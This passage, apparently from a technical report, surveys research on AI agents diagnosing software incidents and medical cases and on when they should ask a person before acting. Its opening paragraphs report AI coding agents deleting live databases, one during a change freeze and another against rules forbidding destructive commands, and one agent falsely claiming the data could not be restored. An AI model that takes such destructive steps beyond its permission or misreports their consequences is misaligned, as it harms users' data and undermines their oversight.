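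Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent. The agent had advised him to keep the new website separate from the existing platform, but he overruled it to save a few dollars a month. He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs every destructive command himself. A list of what the command would delete might have alerted him in time to save the platform, just as the list of new resources had alerted him earlier.

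In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on changes, Fortune reported. The agent told its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. It also told him that he couldn't restore the database, but he did. According to the site of SaaStr, the community Lemkin founded, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Like the PocketOS agent's guess about staging, its claim that the loss was permanent was untested.

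These three cases became news because they went badly, so they can't show how often agents delete the wrong thing. Each owner got the data back, but none could count on that when the command ran.

### When to ask a person

Asking a person usually takes longer than running a query. Suppose an answer takes 15 minutes and is always right. Asking then saves time on average if the chance of a mistake is above 30% when the mistake would waste 50 minutes, or above 0.3% when it would waste 5,000. A two-minute query that settles the question is better still, so an agent should ask mainly about things that no record contains. For example, logs may show that nobody has opened a database for a month, but not that the accountants will need it in December.

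Reviewers also miss mistakes. If a reviewer overlooks one in five, the 0.3% rises to about 0.4%, so asking is still worth the time before a destructive action. But a reviewer who hears only the agent's reasoning may share its false assumption, as Grigorev did. The agent should show exactly what the action will delete or change, how it knows, and whether anyone can undo it. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an Amazon engineer who says people are becoming so reliant on AI that they stop reviewing code altogether. Asking for approval of every small step is likely to encourage that habit.

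An agent should ask permission before overriding an instruction or using a key that nobody gave it for the task, even if it is certain of the cause. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, and Crane had created his key for another purpose. A written rule may not be enough to make an agent ask. Crane says that his project's rules forbade destructive commands, and he argues that the hosting service should require a confirmation that an agent can't fill in itself.

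An agent has less need to ask before acting if the action can be undone. If a service keeps deleted data for 48 hours, a wrong deletion may take 30 minutes to fix instead of 5,000. A 15-minute question is then worth asking only if the chance of a mistake is above 50%, though a two-minute check is still worthwhile above about 7%.

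## What makes agents diagnose better

The simplest way to improve an agent is to warn it about its common mistakes. Kim and colleagues tried this on 70 of OpenRCA's banking tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, the least accurate of their five models. One prompt made the agent write down a hypothesis for each kind of metric, so that it would not skip memory or network metrics. Another described common errors, such as accepting the first anomaly as the root cause, and told the agent to avoid them.

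Neither prompt noticeably improved the diagnoses. The first widened the agent's search to include memory use, which it had previously ignored, but the agent misread the data about as often as before. Given the list of errors, the agent mentioned them in its reasoning and still made them. Residents told to be slow and thorough did no better either.

Kim and colleagues conclude that misreading comes from the way models generate text, and that only a change to the architecture, such as an outside check, can fix it. They tested one weak model in one harness, which isn't enough to establish this. Sonnet 4 fully solved only about 4% of the banking cases at baseline, and a stronger model might make better use of the same warnings.

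Changing what the agent could see helped a little more. Kim and colleagues let the OpenRCA agent's planner see the code writer's code, full output and error messages as well as its summary, and made the planner give the code writer its whole analysis and the overall goal. Errors between the planner and the code writer fell by about 14 percentage points with GPT-5 mini and 15 with Sonnet 4. Investigations took 9.2 steps instead of 11.9 and finished 22% sooner.

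On 41 banking cases, fully correct diagnoses rose for all three models, from 0 to 2 with GPT-5 mini, from 1 to 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 2 to 3 with Solar Pro 2. Each model still failed on more than 90% of the cases. The change only removed a handicap that is absent from the simple harnesses in Bi and colleagues' comparison.

### Checks before and after the investigation

Lu and colleagues turned their catalogue of errors into DiagGuard, a set of checks that fits around an existing agent and leaves its model unchanged. It has two parts, the Grounder and the Verifier, which step in at three moments:

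1. Before the first query, the Grounder gives the agent a profile of the telemetry, showing what the data contain and which directions it could search.
2. Also before the investigation, the Verifier takes the agent through a self-audit that covers evidence agents often skip or misread.
3. When the agent drafts its answer, the Verifier makes it reconcile that answer with the evidence it has gathered.

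The checks contain no information about the right answer. Lu and colleagues applied the same rules in fourteen settings, and accuracy rose in all of them, by 3.5 to 35.1 points. In two settings, they ran ThinkDepth.ai on the 400 incidents of AIOps 2025, once with Qwen and once with Doubao. In the other twelve, they ran six agents, each with both models, on 57 incidents from another benchmark, RCA100.

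mABC with Doubao gained the most, naming the right service in 2 of the 57 incidents without DiagGuard and in 22 with it. ThinkDepth.ai, a much better agent, gained 2 incidents with Qwen and 4 with Doubao, which could be luck in a single run. But all fourteen comparisons improved, which would be very unlikely if the checks did nothing, even though many of the runs share the same incidents.

The best evidence comes from a test that Lu and colleagues repeated five times, with ThinkDepth.ai and Doubao on AIOps 2025.

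| Set-up | Right root cause | Rounds | Cost per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 43.5% | 14.1 | $0.09 |
| With the Grounder | 48.0% | 16.3 | $0.10 |
| With the Verifier | 47.6% | 19.2 | $0.17 |
| With both | 52.5% | 18.7 | $0.16 |

Each set-up's accuracy had a standard deviation of less than 2 points between runs, so a 9-point gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two parts helped about equally and their gains were additive, but the Grounder cost only a cent per incident.

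DiagGuard mostly changed what the agents looked at. On RCA100, the average number of error types per run fell from 1.94 to 1.39. Agents left the supposed link between a caller and the service it called untested in 44.7% of runs, down from 57.3%, and abandoned a data source after a failed query in 4.7%, down from 15.1%. But they misjudged which of the two services had disturbed the other in 13.6% of runs, up from 11.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

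Misreading stayed the same with both DiagGuard and Kim and colleagues' prompts, but only DiagGuard raised accuracy. The harness can't fully explain the difference, because the OpenRCA agent was one of the six that DiagGuard improved. A likelier explanation is that DiagGuard gives the agent facts about the data and asks for checks while the agent can still act on them. The comparison is loose because the models and incidents also differed.

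### Separating a diagnosis from permission to submit it

When Feng and colleagues blocked every answer that came before the sufficiency point, accuracy rose sharply, but their gate relied on knowing where that point was. They then built EVD-Harness, which has to judge sufficiency from the evidence itself. It repeats these steps after each new finding:

1. A ledger adds the finding to the complete patient record.
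2. The harness searches a medical reference, which the researchers compiled from published case reports after removing those used in the benchmark. Its entries link diseases that doctors confuse and state which finding tells them apart.
3. The model sees the record, the matching entries and its own last two actions. It proposes a diagnosis or waits.
4. If it proposes one, a second reviewer, the same model in a separate conversation, explains which findings favour that diagnosis over its rivals. It quotes those findings and names any missing information that could change the choice.
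5. A program checks that each quotation appears word for word in the record, and the reviewer gets one chance to correct a faulty one.
6. The harness submits the diagnosis only if the reviewer accepts it, sees no remaining gap and has quoted real findings. Otherwise it waits.

The quotation check catches invented evidence. It can't catch a real finding that doesn't support the conclusion, which is the reviewer's job.

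The harness raised the accuracy of all five models on MedEVM's 1,050 cases.

| Model | Right, alone | Right, with harness | Answered early, alone → harness | Never answered, alone → harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9% | 75.6% | 50.2% → 14.9% | 2.7% → 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9% | 68.4% | 22.3% → 17.8% | 39.3% → 1.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 62.9% | 36.0% → 14.4% | 16.4% → 6.0% |
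| Kimi K2.6 | 60.2% | 78.0% | 49.6% → 20.4% | 5.3% → 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2% | 85.3% | 11.3% → 10.9% | 59.8% → 8.4% |

The models' outcomes also depended much less on the order of the findings. With the harness, shuffling the findings changed the outcome in 0.9% to 4.5% of cases, compared with 28.5% to 44.5% without it, depending on the model.

### How much of the gain comes from the reference

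The harness combines a new procedure, a reviewer and a body of medical knowledge, so the gains of 12.0 to 51.1 points don't show which part matters. Feng and colleagues therefore tested the harness with parts removed on 200 of the cases. In this table, "procedure only" means the model sees its last two actions and answers in the harness's format, without the medical knowledge or the reviewer.

| Model | Alone | Procedure only | With reviewer | With reference | Full harness |
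|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 59.5% | 57.5% | 63.0% | 72.0% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.5% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 65.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.0% | 46.5% | 50.5% | 58.5% | 63.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.5% | 60.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.5% | 75.0% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 86.5% |

For every model except Opus, most of the gain from the harness depends on the reference. Without the reference, Qwen3-32B scored 3.5 points lower in the harness than alone, and the other three models gained only 3.5 to 8.5 points. Adding the reference to the bare procedure raised these four models' scores by 12 to 22 points, while adding the reviewer raised them by 4 to 11.

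Opus 4.8, by contrast, gained 37.5 of its 49 points from the procedure alone, mainly because it left only 12.5% of these cases open, down from 56%. Another 9 points came from shortening the list of its own past actions. A conversation full of its earlier decisions to wait may have made it more likely to wait again. The rest came from changes in how the harness takes and records the model's answers, which Feng and colleagues did not test individually. The largest gain in the study therefore came mostly from getting one model to answer more often, so similar gains shouldn't be expected from other models.

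How the reference presents its knowledge matters as much as the knowledge itself. With the reviewer in place, three randomly chosen pages added about 1 point over no pages, and three pages chosen for their similarity to the case added 3 to 5. Reorganising those same three pages to show which findings the rival diagnoses share and which separate them added another 4 to 6. Letting the harness follow links to further pages as findings arrived added 2 to 3.5 more.

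An engineer would have to build the equivalent for her own system. One entry might state that a lost cache and a surge in demand both raise requests and errors, but only a surge brings new sessions. RCAFlow's file of troubleshooting rules is similar.

### Calculating whether to ask

EVD-Harness leaves the judgment of sufficiency to a reviewer. The method in *Value of Information* calculates whether another question is worth asking, using a language model to supply the probabilities. It works in four steps:

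1. The model assigns a probability to each possibility on a given list, such as 15 diseases.
2. For each question it might ask, the model predicts how the user would answer if each possibility were true. Questions have a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no, which keeps the calculation small.
3. For each answer, the program adds the question and the imagined answer to the conversation, and the model estimates the probabilities again.
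4. From these estimates the program calculates the net value of each question, and the agent follows the one-step rule.

The researchers set the losses rather than having the model estimate them. A correct animal guess earned 1 point, a correct diagnosis earned 10, and each question carried the same fixed penalty in both games. The agent asked more questions about the patient than a rule based on confidence alone would have allowed, as the higher stakes warrant.

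The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and price. This is a demanding comparison because the researchers tuned the alternatives separately for each price, while the method needs no tuning. It lost at the two highest prices in a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash on the two guessing games combined.

| Price per question | Value-of-information method | Best tuned alternative |
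|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

An agent with accurate probabilities that asks only when the net value of asking is positive can't, on average, do worse than one that acts at once. The agent in the last row did worse, so it probably overestimated the value of its questions.

Re-estimating the probabilities in step 3 could produce such an error. Under Bayes' rule, the probabilities after each answer must average out to the present one, but a language model's estimates may not. Suppose it gives a disease 60% now and would give it 70% after either answer. The question is worthless, but with 10 points at stake the calculation gives it a value of 1 point. A harness could compare the average with the starting probability and discard questions where they differ.

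The model's probabilities were also less well calibrated for diseases than for animals. The method has so far worked only with a given list of possibilities and questions.

### Training a model to stop

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) tried to teach the model itself to judge when it has enough evidence. They started from simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. After each answer from the patient, another model tried to diagnose the case 50 times, and the researchers used the share of correct diagnoses to measure how much the conversation had revealed. They then looked for turning points, where a single answer raised that share by at least 50 percentage points.

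For each turning point, the researchers made a near copy of the conversation by having GPT-4o replace the last question repeatedly until the success rate fell below 30%. They labeled the original "stop" and the copy "continue". Because the two differed only in one question and its answer, a model could not tell them apart by length or tone. GPT-4o also wrote an explanation for each label, and the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the explanations and labels.

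A model given ordinary training, on randomly chosen points from the same conversations, became more likely to stop as a conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had revealed. After training on CaRT's pairs, the likelihood of stopping rose sharply when the decisive answer arrived. CaRT also stopped at better moments than a rule that always asked the same average number of questions, while ordinary training did no better than that rule. On skin diseases, which were not in the training data, ordinary training did worse than the rule, and CaRT still did better, but by a smaller margin.

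The evidence that the written explanations help is weaker than the evidence for the pairs. On 102 conversations, half of them altered, the model made the right decision 56.7% of the time before training, 84.9% after training on pairs without explanations, and 66.3% after training with the full method. Liu and colleagues point out that a simple classifier could more easily separate the full method's internal representations. That test used only about 30 conversations, so its margin of error is wide.

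CaRT teaches a model when to stop asking, while a separate model chooses the questions. Kriz and colleagues (2026) train with Twenty Questions and reward informative questions. An agent needs both skills, because recognising a decisive answer helps only if the right question has been asked.

### Supplying a causal map

The one error DiagGuard did not reduce was swapping the roles of caller and called service. An obvious remedy is a map of causes and effects. Causely, a commercial product, maintains such a map of a running system, showing which parts depend on which and how problems in one cause problems in another. An agent can query the map instead of inferring these relationships from raw telemetry.

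In May 2026 the company published a test in which it injected faults into a demonstration shop of 24 services. It ran Claude Code, Codex and a third agent, HolmesGPT, with two different models, each with and without the map. With the map, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 75% to 100%. The agents also reached a diagnosis in 63% less time, made 78% fewer tool calls and cost 57% less to run.

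The company sells the product, and a demonstration shop is far easier to map completely than a system that dozens of teams change every day. The test also doesn't show whether the agents reasoned better or just repeated a conclusion the product had already reached. Either would be useful to an on-call engineer, but in the second case the accuracy comes from the map, and an agent would repeat the map's mistakes. Riddell and colleagues also gave their models a map of the system, and those models still blamed the service that had only reported a fault, so a diagram of connections is evidently not enough. A map that also shows how each fault would affect neighbouring services may be enough, but that needs an independent test.

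### Choosing between asking, testing and answering

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) brings several of these ideas together. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes how a single language model plays a panel of five doctors:

- One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses with their probabilities.
- One picks the tests that would best separate them.
- One argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that could refute it.
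- One objects to expensive tests that would add little.
- One checks the panel's work for consistency.

After a discussion, the panel asks the patient a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis.

The researchers tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The panel starts with a short summary of the case. A second model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only when the panel asks for it. Each visit and test has a realistic price. If the panel orders a test that the original report never mentions, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because refusing would reveal which tests mattered.

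With OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, the panel diagnosed 79.9% of the cases correctly, compared with 78.6% for o3 alone. The main benefit for a strong model like o3 was ordering fewer unnecessary tests, which cut the average bill from $7,850 to $2,396. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel.

Microsoft published a newer version in *Science* in October 2026. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of the journal cases, while generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. According to the Korean news report 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, physicians without references got 22% of the journal cases right. The report also cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists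 or whole teams would handle cases like these in a real hospital.

The objection weakens the result on the journal cases, because generalists are the wrong comparison group for them. It applies less to the emergency cases, where the gap is still 33 points. Both results come from simulations in which every question gets a clear reply. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

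The benchmark assigns a price to every test but no penalty to a wrong diagnosis. It can show that one system reaches the same accuracy as another for less money, but not how much testing a patient should have, because that depends on how much a wrong diagnosis would harm the patient.

### Better reading or more evidence

Many of these remedies change what an agent looks at or when it stops. Researchers have to keep the evidence fixed to find out whether a remedy also improves how the agent interprets it. Feng and colleagues did this with DiagnosisArena, a set of multiple-choice cases that give the model all the information at once.

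| Model | Alone | Majority of six answers | With reference | With reference and reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.1% | 58.0% | 64.8% | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.0% | 53.6% | 59.9% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.2% | 51.7% | 51.8% | 49.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 63.7% | 64.9% | 72.6% | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.8% | 67.3% | 77.6% | 69.8% |

The reference raised every model's accuracy on the same facts, by 8 to 11 points for four of them and by less than 2 for Qwen3-32B. The reviewer, which had helped on MedEVM, lowered accuracy by 2 to 8 points. It can only hold an answer back, which helps when a later finding may settle the case, but here an unanswered case counted as wrong. Taking the majority of six answers from one model gained at most 4 points, as expected if the answers tend to share the same mistakes.

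Knowing what each possible cause would produce also helped Gogleva and colleagues' models. In both experiments, the help was a statement that an observation is expected under one cause and not another, which is a likelihood ratio in words. Kim and colleagues' warnings and DiagGuard's checks told agents to look further and compare more carefully, but not what a given reading would mean.

Such knowledge covers only causes that somebody has written down. Palcuie's note helps with the lost cache, but even thousands of such notes would not cover a fault nobody has seen before. For a new fault, the agent has to work out for itself what each explanation predicts, then run a query that could prove it wrong.
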